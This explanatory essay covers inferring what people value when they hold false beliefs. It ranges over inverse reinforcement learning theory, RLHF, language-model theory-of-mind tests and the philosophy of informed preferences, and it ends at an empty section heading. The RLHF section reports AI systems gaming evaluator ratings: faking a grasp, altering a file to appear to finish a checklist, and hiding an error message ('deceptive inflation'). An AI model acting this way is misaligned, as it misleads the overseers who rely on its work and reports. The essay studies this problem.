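Skalse and Abate prove that a very broad class of behavioural models is not robust to any error in the transition function. The class contains every model in which a person's behaviour stays the same when we move reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's expected reward. This is true of perfect planners and Boltzmann-rational people, and probably of most other sensible models, because such a change gives the person no reason to act differently.

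The theorem covers a person's false beliefs as well as the observer's errors about the world. A person plans with their subjective dynamics, T̃. If the observer assumes they plan with the real transition function, T, it is wrong about the person even though it is right about the world. In the equation above, f then contains T and g contains T̃, and the theorem applies whenever the two differ.

A choice between two actions shows why. Priya often gets an itchy rash, and each time she can take a tablet or do nothing. She values doing nothing at 0. The tablet either clears the rash, which she values at +2, or makes her drowsy without clearing it, which she values at −4. The tablet works 90% of the time, but she thinks it works only 50% of the time. She therefore expects a value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1 from taking it, and with α = 1 she takes it 27% of the time.

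An observer that watches her for years can work out from the 27% that the tablet has an expected value of −1 to her. If it assumes that she knows the real success rate, it looks for values that satisfy

0.9 × (value of clear skin) + 0.1 × (value of drowsiness) = −1

Many pairs of values do so:

| Explanation | Value of clear skin | Value of drowsiness | Real expected value of the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
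| She dislikes taking tablets, whatever happens | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| She doesn't mind the rash but hates drowsiness | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| She wants clear skin but can't bear drowsiness | 2 | −28 | −1 |
| Her real values, which the observer rejects | 2 | −4 | +1.4 |

The tablet is bad for her under every explanation that fits, so the observer will advise against it whichever one it picks, even though, by her own values, she would be better off taking it. More observations of the same choice won't correct the mistake, because they only confirm the 27%.

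### How large the error can be

Priya was badly wrong about the tablet, but even a small false belief is not guaranteed to cause only a small error in the inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. In 2023, they had presumed that the inferred reward would be similar to the true one in that case.

The difference between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation first removes any differences that can't affect how the reward functions rank policies, then scales both to the same size and compares them. A distance of 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means that they are almost unrelated. A small distance limits how much a person could lose if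 a system pursued one reward function instead of the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for the same broad class of behavioural models, any error in the transition function, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. They prove an equally severe result for the discount factor, which sets how much less a person values later rewards. This is worrying in practice because, as they note, published estimates of this factor vary widely.

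One of their examples uses a grid on which a person can step up, down, left or right. On an ordinary floor, the person lands where they aimed. On a slippery floor, a step to the right lands them directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Now compare two reward functions, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Where the person lands | First reward function | Second reward function |
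|---|---|---|
| Directly to the right | 1 | −1 |
| Up and to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Down and to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Average on a slippery floor | 1 | 1 |

Moves to the left have the same numbers with the signs reversed. Someone who thinks the floor is slippery behaves identically with either reward function. But on an ordinary floor the first favours going right and the second left, so the distance between the two reward functions is 1.

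An observer that assumes the person is planning for an ordinary floor sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it must infer the same reward function. The two people's actual reward functions are 1 apart, so the inferred one is at least 0.5 away from what at least one of them wants.

The same thing can happen when the two transition functions are almost identical. Suppose Priya thinks the tablet works 89% of the time instead of 90%. With her values of +2 and −4, this hardly matters, because she expects 1.34 from the tablet instead of 1.4. But a bus driver might value clear skin at 21 and drowsiness at −179, because drowsiness could lose her her licence. If she also believes the success rate is 89%, she expects 0.89 × 21 + 0.11 × (−179) = −1 and tends to avoid the tablet. At the real rate of 90%, it is worth +1 to her. An error of one percentage point has reversed her choice, and an observer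 that doesn't know about the error will infer that the tablet is bad for her.

The general formula for a choice like this is:

real value − believed value = (real probability − believed probability) × (value of success − value of failure)

A small false belief can therefore have a large effect when the outcome matters a lot. In the vaccine example, the parent's estimate of the chance of serious harm was wrong by only about 5 percentage points. But because the parent gave the child's health a weight of 1,000, the mistake changed the expected value of vaccinating by 50 times the trouble of going to the clinic.

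Tiny errors in measuring behaviour can also mislead the observer. Two people with very weak and opposite preferences act almost identically, so the observer can confuse one with the other. Skalse and Abate prove that this weakness affects every behavioural model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann rule.

These are worst-case results, so a single troublesome pair of reward functions can rule out a guarantee even if the observer would be nearly right about almost everyone. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer could do better if it knew which rewards were likely and its model were robust for those.

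### Evidence that small errors can stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they first proved a negative result. When actions can vary continuously, an observer's model of the person can be extremely close to the truth and still lead to an error more than half as large as the maximum possible.

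One example is a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden quantity θ determines which numbers have the highest reward, with high numbers best if θ is near 1 and low numbers best if θ is near 0. The person nearly always chooses as the observer expects. But if θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than expected to choose from a tiny interval around one particular number. If that number is 1 and the observer sees the person choose it, the observer concludes that θ is about 1 when it is really about 0. This can happen even when the observer's model of the person is almost identical to the correct model on average, because the interval can be extremely narrow.

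Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to match the exact actions in the data. They then prove that the error is limited under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

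average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here c is a positive number that measures how strongly the condition holds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the observer's model predicts, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. So as the observer's model improves, the largest possible average error falls in proportion to D.

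For false beliefs about what actions do, they add a second limit:

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the largest total difference between the person's transition probabilities and the observer's for any one action, and γ is the discount factor. If the observer's assumptions about the person's beliefs become accurate, Δ goes to zero, and so does the upper bound on the error.

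The second limit can be very loose, though. One test problem had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98. Here D can be as large as 75,000 × Δ, so a Δ of only 0.01 allows a D of up to 750. The observer was choosing among rewards between 1 and 4, so the squared error can't exceed 9 anyway. Unless c is very large, the formula guarantees almost nothing in this case, and the experiments are better evidence that small errors stay small.

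### Grids and moon landings

Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing three small grids towards a goal worth 3 points. They could instead stop at a nearer square worth 1 point, and they had to avoid lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going the wrong way, but the simulated people underestimated this risk. The more they underestimated it, the more readily they headed for the distant goal. An observer that assumed they knew the risk had to infer how much the goal was worth to them. Its error grew steadily with the difference between their behaviour and its predictions.

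The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander. The observer watched a simulated pilot fly and had to infer where the landing pad was. Some pilots were wrong about how strongly the engines pushed the spacecraft, and others were still learning to fly.

The last test used ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate all ten together and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play towards this program. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the model improved.

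This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The observer's model moved directly towards the right answer, whereas a researcher improving a model of real people may fix one mistake and introduce another. The observer also had to infer only one number in each task and already knew everything else about what the person wanted.

### Why both results can be true

The two sets of results ask for different guarantees and make different assumptions.

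| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the person might have | Any, unless the observer can rule some out | Those that a chosen set of numbers can describe |
| Can several rewards fit the data equally well? | Yes | No, they assume that one fits best |
| How they measure error | By how differently two rewards rank policies | By the squared difference between the numbers |
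| Which cases they cover | The worst case | The average over datasets, if behaviour is log-concave |

Priya's tablet shows how much the range of possible rewards matters. Suppose the observer already knows that she values drowsiness at −4 and only has to infer how much she values clear skin. The true value is 2. As before, the observer wrongly assumes that she knows the tablet works 90% of the time.

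| Success rate Priya believes in | Value of clear skin the observer infers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.00 |
| 89% | 1.93 |
| 85% | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.33 |
| 70% | 0.67 |
| 50% | −0.67 |

The error now shrinks steadily as her belief approaches the truth. Knowing one of her values rules out the odd combinations that made the earlier errors possible, such as a dislike of tablets whatever they do. But a large false belief still causes a large error, and at 50% the observer concludes that she would rather keep the rash.

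Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' assumptions, pointing out that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour and that two numerically close rewards can still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that nobody has shown log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues themselves describe a simple grid where it fails because going up is the best move when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on their limit where log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad answer without knowing it.

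So better models of people's beliefs are likely to help when the observer already knows most of what someone might want. The experiments support this, though only for small tasks. The guarantee fails when the observer has to consider every possible value, which is closer to the situation of a system learning what people care about in general. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully before using them and combining behaviour with other evidence.

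### Training on people's ratings

So far, the observer has watched people act, but companies that train language models more often ask people to judge what the model does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these evaluators rate or compare the model's outputs, a program infers a reward function from their judgements, and further training adjusts the model to score highly on it. Developers have used RLHF or variations of it to train ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

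The observer here is the program that infers the reward. It usually assumes that evaluators know what the system did, but they may not. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a well-known case from 2017 in which researchers used RLHF to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos, and some thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their approval taught the system to put the hand in front of the ball.

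The evaluators valued the right thing but had a false belief about what had happened. The program treated their ratings as if they had seen the truth, as Observer A did with the parent, and inferred that they liked a hand hovering in front of a ball.

Lang and Forré cite later examples. In a 2024 experiment, a simulated evaluator couldn't see whether the system had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the system learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file so that a simulated evaluator would believe it had completed a checklist. In a third study, by Wen and colleagues, language models led real people with limited time or expertise to think that answers to questions and programming tasks were better than they were.

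RLHF adds a danger that doesn't arise when an observer only watches someone. Training searches for behaviour that gets high ratings, so if evaluators overrate some kind of behaviour, the system is likely to find it and do more of it.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Leon Lang and colleagues studied this problem in the 2024 paper *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, an evaluator sees only part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and bases their rating on the value they expect. Ordinary RLHF instead treats the rating as a judgement of what actually happened.

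The table gives invented numbers for a system that someone has asked to repair a computer program.

| What the system does | Real value | Value the evaluator sees in it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault and says little | 10 | 6 | 4 too low |
| Repairs the fault, then spends time on a long report of its work | 8 | 8 | None |
| Leaves the fault and hides the error message | 0 | 9 | 9 too high |

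RLHF favours hiding the error message because that gets the highest rating. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system gets a better rating by making evaluators overestimate its performance more. If the evaluators learn to spot hidden errors, training will favour the long report instead. They call this overjustification, because the system gives up real value to stop evaluators from underestimating its performance.

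They prove that when ordinary RLHF produces a policy that is worse than the best one, at least one of these two things must have happened, assuming that what the system does fully determines what the evaluator sees. For any policy, the average rating minus the average real value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that RLHF chooses is rated at least as high as the best policy but has a lower real value, so this difference is larger for the chosen policy than for the best one. Evaluators must therefore overestimate the chosen policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

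Neither failure requires the system to intend to deceive anyone. It only has to repeat whatever earned high ratings during training.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

With an accurate model of evaluators' beliefs, a program could connect each rating to the behaviour the evaluators thought they were judging. Lang and colleagues represented a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, and showed with small theoretical examples that modelling such beliefs can make feedback more useful. But Lang and Forré think it is unrealistic to expect people to form probabilities for whole sequences. They suggest that people think in terms of features instead, such as whether the hand grasped the ball.

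In their model, R(k) is how much the evaluator values feature k. The program uses two different descriptions of the same event:

real value = Σ (how far feature k is really present) × R(k)

rating = Σ (how far the evaluator believes feature k is present) × R(k)

Both sums run over all the features. Suppose grasping is the only feature that matters, and an evaluator gives 10 points to a video in which the hand is in front of the ball but has not grasped it. If the program correctly assumes that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, it infers that R(grasp) = 10. It then gives the actual behaviour a value of 0 × 10 = 0, and future training rewards real grasps.

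This doesn't always settle what the evaluator values. Suppose an evaluator always believes that a firm grasp and a gentle movement are either both present or both absent. A rating of 10 then shows only that the values of the two features add up to 10. If the hand can actually grasp the ball firmly without moving gently, the program can't work out what that is worth. If firm grasps are always gentle in reality, the program never needs the separate values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ratings determine the real value of everything the system might do if the evaluator's beliefs about what they see span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

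The proof assumes that the program knows the evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, which Lang and Forré accept is unrealistic. They show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings still determine the answer within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers can already translate some of these representations into concepts that people understand. Their paper is theoretical and offers no experimental evidence that this method would work.

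An evaluator can also see everything and still misjudge it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof that the evaluator isn't skilled enough to check. The evaluator may also be wrong about what the system can do. Suppose a delivery robot can take the stairs or a ramp, and the evaluator rates each plan before the robot moves. Arriving is worth 10 points, falling is worth −20, and taking the slower ramp subtracts 2. The evaluator thinks the robot falls on the stairs half the time, so they rate the stairs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 and the ramp at 8. In fact the robot falls only once in 100 attempts, so the stairs are worth 9.7.

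A program that assumes the evaluator knows the real risk can explain the −5 only by inferring that the evaluator values a fall at −1,490. As with Priya's tablet, the program has mistaken a false belief about a probability for an extreme value. The robot would then take the ramp even where the risk of falling on the stairs was 1 in 500, although the stairs would be better by the evaluator's real values.

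Correcting for false beliefs can also go wrong if the evaluators don't hold them. Suppose an evaluator sees that the robot hand is only in front of the ball and gives it 3 points for getting close. A program that assumes the evaluator was fooled will infer that a real grasp is worth only 3 points and that getting close is worth nothing.

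## Do current language models separate what a person believes from what they value?

As far as anyone has tested, current language models only partly separate what a person believes from what they value. The strongest models of 2026 can usually keep track of what different people know. But researchers have mostly tested beliefs and values in separate experiments, so it is still unclear whether a model would correctly attribute a puzzling choice to a mistaken belief or an unusual value.

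Observers A and B used an explicit formula to connect a parent's beliefs and values to a decision, but a language model usually has no such formula. It takes a description of what someone did and produces an answer. Its assumptions about how people act come from its training text and evaluators' ratings, including any mistakes in them. Researchers can only identify these assumptions by testing the model.

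The first tests used stories like the one about Sally and Anne. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over the results. Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT models solved standard false-belief stories about as often as young children, but other researchers found that small changes to a story could make models fail. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and found that the larger ones were more sensitive to what a character knew. In these stories the character's goal is obvious, so a model only has to work out the belief.

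### When the user holds the false belief

Models have more trouble acknowledging a false belief when the user holds it than when a third person does. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released in or after May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user wrote "I believe that…". For a third person's beliefs, such as "Mary believes that…", the difference was 1.6%. The models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

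In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person test with ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They used 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. A typical question was "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer was always yes.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on wording. With "I believe", they were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" they were right 14 points more often when X was false. The five largest models did well when a user claimed to be 80% confident of something false, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed 100% confidence.

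Nguyen and Salim thought the models were instead answering whether X was true. They tested this by adding an instruction to the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when X was false.

| How the user expressed the belief | No instruction | Told to check the facts | Told not to check the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
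| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

Adding a one-sentence instruction removed much of the problem, so these models can often recognise a false belief but don't always do so without being told to. However, the right answer was always yes, so part of the improvement may have come from the instruction simply making models say yes more often.

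This matters for inferring values because a parent's false belief about a vaccine may explain why they refuse it, and a model that only identifies the belief as false could miss that explanation. However, the test measured only whether models confirm beliefs, so it doesn't show whether they would misjudge what the parent values.

### From a belief to an action

Knowing what someone believes doesn't help a model much unless it can work out what follows from that belief. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*. In one example, three people, A, B and C, need the earliest possible meeting at 14:00, 15:00 or 16:00. At first, everyone is free at all three times. Then B becomes busy at 14:00 and C becomes busy at 15:00, and each tells only A.

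If each person chooses the earliest time they think is possible, A will propose 16:00, B 15:00 and C 14:00. A model that answers 16:00 for all three has found the only time that works, but its answers for B and C are wrong because they rely on information B and C don't have.

The full study used a harder version of this task, with five people and 16 time slots, and a simulated household in which people move objects while others are out of the room. The researchers asked separately about five things:

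- what had happened
- which evidence each person had received
- what each person now believed
- what someone with that belief should do
- whether the model could complete the task itself.

The researchers asked each question in a new conversation, so a mistake in one answer couldn't affect the next. In some conditions they also told the model what evidence each person had or what that person believed.

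The table shows results from the household. The first two columns cover 247 outdated beliefs about where an object was. The last two cover 40 tasks in which the model directed two simulated people by giving them jobs, sending them messages or telling them to explore.

| Model | Out-of-date beliefs identified | The same, when told each person's evidence | Tasks completed | Tasks completed when told the beliefs |
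|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9% | 23% | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7% | 24% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40% | 81% | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 83% | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 100% | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 97% | 38 | 40 |

The small models almost always missed false beliefs. Gemini and GPT usually identified them, and Claude did so less reliably. When a person had no idea where an object was, Claude correctly identified this only 48% of the time.

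Qwen3.5-27B improved the most when told the correct beliefs, probably because it could act on beliefs reasonably well but often failed to work them out. The three strongest models already completed nearly every task, so they had little room to improve.

Qwen3.5-9B had a different problem. It could answer questions about a person's beliefs but couldn't plan around them. When Yin and colleagues told it someone's beliefs and asked where that person would fetch an object from, it was right 216 times out of 218. But in 35 of the 40 household tasks, it never gave anyone a job and spent its turns exploring instead.

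For comparison, a fixed script that relied on what each person believed completed 42 of 43 tasks. One that relied on the true state of the house completed only 13, apparently because it told people to fetch things from places they didn't know about.

In the calendar task, Claude identified all 455 sets of beliefs correctly but found the best plan in only 309 cases. It struggled mostly with planning. Even when given the beliefs in symbols, it found the best plan in 283 of 335 cases, compared with 232 without that help. Performance on one test also predicts little about performance on another, since Claude missed over a third of the out-of-date beliefs in the household test despite its perfect score on calendar beliefs.

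The planning scores are weaker evidence of understanding other people than they seem. In 96% of cases, the plan that was best in reality was also best given what the person knew, so a model could ignore the person's beliefs and still be right. In the 19 cases where the two plans differed in cost, Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, Claude and GPT got 10 each, and the two smaller models got none.

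All the people were simulated. The researchers ran each task only once, so differences of one or two tasks mean little. More importantly, the researchers always told the model each person's goal, so the study can't show whether a model would mistake a false belief for an unusual goal.

### Deep values and surface preferences

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests the other half of the problem, which is whether a language model that sees someone's choices learns the value behind them or a surface feature that happens to go with it. In its example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An AI healthcare assistant might learn that the patient wants good explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors.

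The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. In one set of examples, a user repeatedly chooses an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 of these choices, then predicts whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm but is informal or one that promotes justice but is formal. If it predicts the first, it has followed the value rather than the style.

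The deep values came from two established lists, one of moral duties by the philosopher W. D. Ross and one of social values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Crowdworkers checked that the surface preferences seemed shallow. Among the pairs the researchers kept, people's ratings correctly separated deep values from surface preferences about 90% of the time.

Across nine widely used models, predictions followed the deep value only 30% of the time. Every model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to generalise from the deep value helped somewhat, but they stayed below 50%.

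The examples don't determine a right answer, so the models didn't necessarily get the users wrong. The value and the style predict all 40 choices equally well, which is the identifiability problem again. The 30% figure shows that the models lean towards surface features when the evidence fits both explanations. That is a worrying assumption for a system that acts on someone's behalf, because people generally care more about avoiding harm than about formal language.

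The benchmark also leaves out the users' beliefs. A person might choose formal agents because they believe formal agents make fewer dangerous mistakes. They would then value formality only as a way to avoid those mistakes, and a model would need information about that belief to predict the final choice correctly.

### Adding an explicit model

Some researchers combine a language model with Bayesian inverse planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) takes this approach, as does *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025). In the second, the language model estimates how likely someone with a certain goal and belief would be to take each action, and a formula combines the estimates. The formula compares two explanations by multiplying three ratios:

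odds = (fit with earlier actions) × (fit with the latest action) × (fit of the belief with what the person has seen)

(The paper adds logarithms of the ratios, which gives the same ranking.)

Suppose Nora takes a wine glass from a shelf and opens the fridge. Her flatmate moved the wine from the fridge to a cupboard this morning, and Nora was probably in the room at the time. She may want wine and wrongly think it is still in the fridge, or she may want milk and know that it is there. With invented probabilities, the comparison looks like this:

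| Evidence | Wants wine, false belief | Wants milk, true belief | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes a wine glass | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| She opens the fridge | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| She holds this belief, given what she has seen | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The ratios multiply to 1.1, so the two explanations are almost equally likely. If the observer learns that Nora was out when her flatmate moved the wine, the 0.10 might rise to 0.90. The odds would then be ten to one that she wants wine.

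Writing the calculation out like this lets a researcher see which beliefs and goals the system considered and which evidence it used to choose between them. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* similarly combines language-model and probabilistic parts. One model structure accounted for people's judgements of desires, of beliefs about the physical surroundings, and of beliefs about relationships.

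The calculation still needs numbers, and if a language model supplies them, the result will reflect that model's assumptions about people. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models assume people are more rational than they are. A hybrid built on such a model would give too little probability to slips and poor planning. The models in that study are now old, and the newer tests described here don't show whether the tendency has gone away, because they measure other abilities.

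### A robot that keeps track of what someone has seen

An observer can sometimes learn what a person believes without interpreting their actions. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a robot that follows a person around a house and estimates where the person thinks objects are. It keeps one map of the objects for itself and another for the person, and both start from the same tidy house.

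Whenever the robot sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing from the position of their hips and shoulders. It then works out which objects they could see without a wall in the way and updates their map. If it loses sight of them, it calculates a plausible route between the last sighting and the next, and assumes they saw whatever was visible along it.

The main test took place in a simulated house. The parents leave, the children throw a party where most of the objects get moved, and one parent comes home and walks through the rooms. The robot estimated where the parent thought each object was, with an average error of 0.36 metres. Simulator errors alone could account for up to about 0.25 metres of that.

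Kolb and colleagues then used the two maps to decide what to tell the parent. For activities such as cooking or doing the laundry, the robot listed the objects whose location the parent had wrong, and a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, picked the relevant ones. When the model considered one object at a time and reasoned before answering, 77% of its picks were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it considered the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its picks were relevant.

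The simulated parent noticed everything in view and updated their memory by the same rules as the robot. Real people overlook things and forget them, so the error would probably be larger with them. The team also ran the system on a real robot, but the measurements come from the simulator.

The robot avoids much of the difficulty of separating beliefs from values because it infers beliefs from what the parent could see rather than from what they chose. This would be much harder for an assistant to do with beliefs about vaccines. It would have to know what the parent had read and heard, and which of it they trusted.

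### Simulated people who refuse vaccines

Language models can also simulate people who refuse vaccines. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 100 Americans, each assigned an age, education, religion and political affiliation. Each week the characters read news and one another's posts about COVID, learned about a policy such as a $50 reward, and rated how likely they were to get vaccinated. The most accurate simulation used Llama 3.1, and over 35 weeks its level of vaccine hesitancy differed from real survey data by an average of 2.82 percentage points.

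A summary of the characters' conversations listed distrust of institutions, weak incentives and conflicting information as the main obstacles to vaccination. These findings are less interesting because the models did not arrive at them independently. In their instructions, the researchers had already told each character that people may refuse vaccination because of distrust, politics, family influence or confirmation bias. They also gave confidence, complacency and convenience as causes of hesitancy, and described how hesitancy varied by race, education, sex and age.

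The instructions also partly built in the effects of policy by telling characters to trust government policies and to become more willing to get vaccinated when they heard of one.

The researchers guided the models this heavily because, in early trials, those with safety training tended to favour vaccination and to shift position too easily after reading something in its favour. The team told the models to be stubborn where that suited the character. It also adjusted how spread out the characters' answers were until the initial level of hesitancy came close to the real figure of 45%, though GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 still missed it by more than 20 points.

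The simulation may be useful for exploring how opinions spread, though its creators warn against using it to guide policy. But it isn't evidence that language models understand why people refuse. To test that, researchers would have to leave the reasons out of the instructions and compare the characters' explanations with those of real people with the same backgrounds.

### What a direct test would look like

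A direct test would keep the refusal the same and change one other fact at a time. The model would have to estimate both whether the parent cares about the child's health and whether the parent holds a false belief. Observer B's numbers from the earlier vaccine example show how the two estimates should move:

| What the model learns besides the refusal | Parent cares | Parent holds the false belief |
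|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 75% |
| The parent thinks the vaccine seriously harms 1 child in 20 | 96% | 100% |
| The parent knows the true risk | 1% | 0% |
| The parent goes to great trouble to protect the child in other ways | 96% | 96% |
| The parent makes no such effort | 23% | 31% |

(As before, a caring parent makes the effort with probability 0.9 and an indifferent one with probability 0.1.)

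A model with different priors would give different percentages, but they should rise and fall in the same way. Learning that the parent was mistaken should make the model more confident that the parent cares. A model that judges every refusal by the true risks would miss this, even if it did well on stories about Sally and Anne.

None of the studies above runs this test, though others may have. Yin and colleagues vary people's beliefs but tell the model those people's goals, while Ashkinaze and colleagues vary people's preferences and leave out their beliefs.

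Predicting how real people respond would be a more demanding test, because a wrong explanation can fit a past choice and still fail to predict the next one. Such tests are rare. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined 113 works on systems that model other people or agents. They looked for experiments in which a researcher or system chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored a prediction of that response. Only two works did this in their main evaluation, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots. None of the 25 works on language models did it in any experiment. Jiang and Wang caution that their sample doesn't represent the whole field.

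Researchers could adapt a proposed negotiation experiment to vaccination. A model would read a conversation with a parent who has refused a vaccine for their child, then predict the chance that the parent would accept after hearing safety data, and the chance after an offer of an easier appointment. A coin toss would decide whether the parent received the data or the offer. The score for each prediction would be (p − Y)², where p is the predicted chance and Y is 1 if the parent accepts and 0 if not, so lower scores are better.

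The model would have to beat two simpler predictors, one given the conversation but not the offer, and one given only each offer's average success rate. If it beat both, it would have learned something about which parents respond to safety data and which respond to an easier appointment.

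## What should an assistant do when it thinks a person is mistaken?

When an assistant thinks a person is mistaken, it can serve the choice they have made or their informed preference, which is what they would want if their relevant factual beliefs were correct. It also has to respect their right to make the decision, even if they are likely to decide badly. A false belief can make these aims conflict, which they rarely do otherwise.

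In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thinks the onlooker may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks the onlooker should only warn him, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people too delirious, agitated or distracted to think properly. An assistant nearly always has time to warn the person it is talking to, so Mill's argument for force seldom applies to it.

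The philosopher Bernard Williams (1979) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, even though he thinks he does and his belief would explain why he drank it. This case is easy because nobody doubts what the man wants. Telling him that the bottle contains petrol serves his informed preference and leaves the decision with him.

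De Font-Reaulx describes a harder case, a smoker who values smoking because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and who would not smoke otherwise. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help him smoke, and leaves the question open. A real assistant would not know that he would stop if he knew the facts. Suppose two smokers, Joe and Carla, both think smoking is harmless. Both value a serious illness at −100, and smoking actually raises their chance of one by 20 percentage points. These numbers are invented. The value of smoking for each of them can be calculated with de Font-Reaulx's formula, which adds the intrinsic value of smoking to its expected effect on other outcomes.

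| | Joe | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic value of smoking | 5 | 30 |
| Total value, if smoking were harmless | 5 | 30 |
| Total value, given the real risk | 5 − 20 = −15 | 30 − 20 = +10 |

Joe and Carla behave alike and hold the same false belief, but only Joe would want to stop smoking if he knew the truth. An assistant that hid Carla's cigarettes to serve her informed preference would be wrong about that preference.

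### The case for informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi (1977) distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He thought it absurd to say we are as obliged to satisfy people's unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. But he also held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. An adviser who follows Harsanyi may correct a person's facts and reasoning, but may not replace their goals with better ones.

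Peter Railton (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would be hard for him to digest, but clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. The question is about what Lonnie-Plus would advise, rather than what he would want for himself, because the two are in different situations. For instance, Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a second medical opinion, but he might well want Lonnie to get one.

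This gives an assistant a reasonable aim. With the caring parent who falsely believed the vaccine was dangerous, the assistant would try to correct the belief but would not need to tell the parent how much to care about the child.

### Objections and replies

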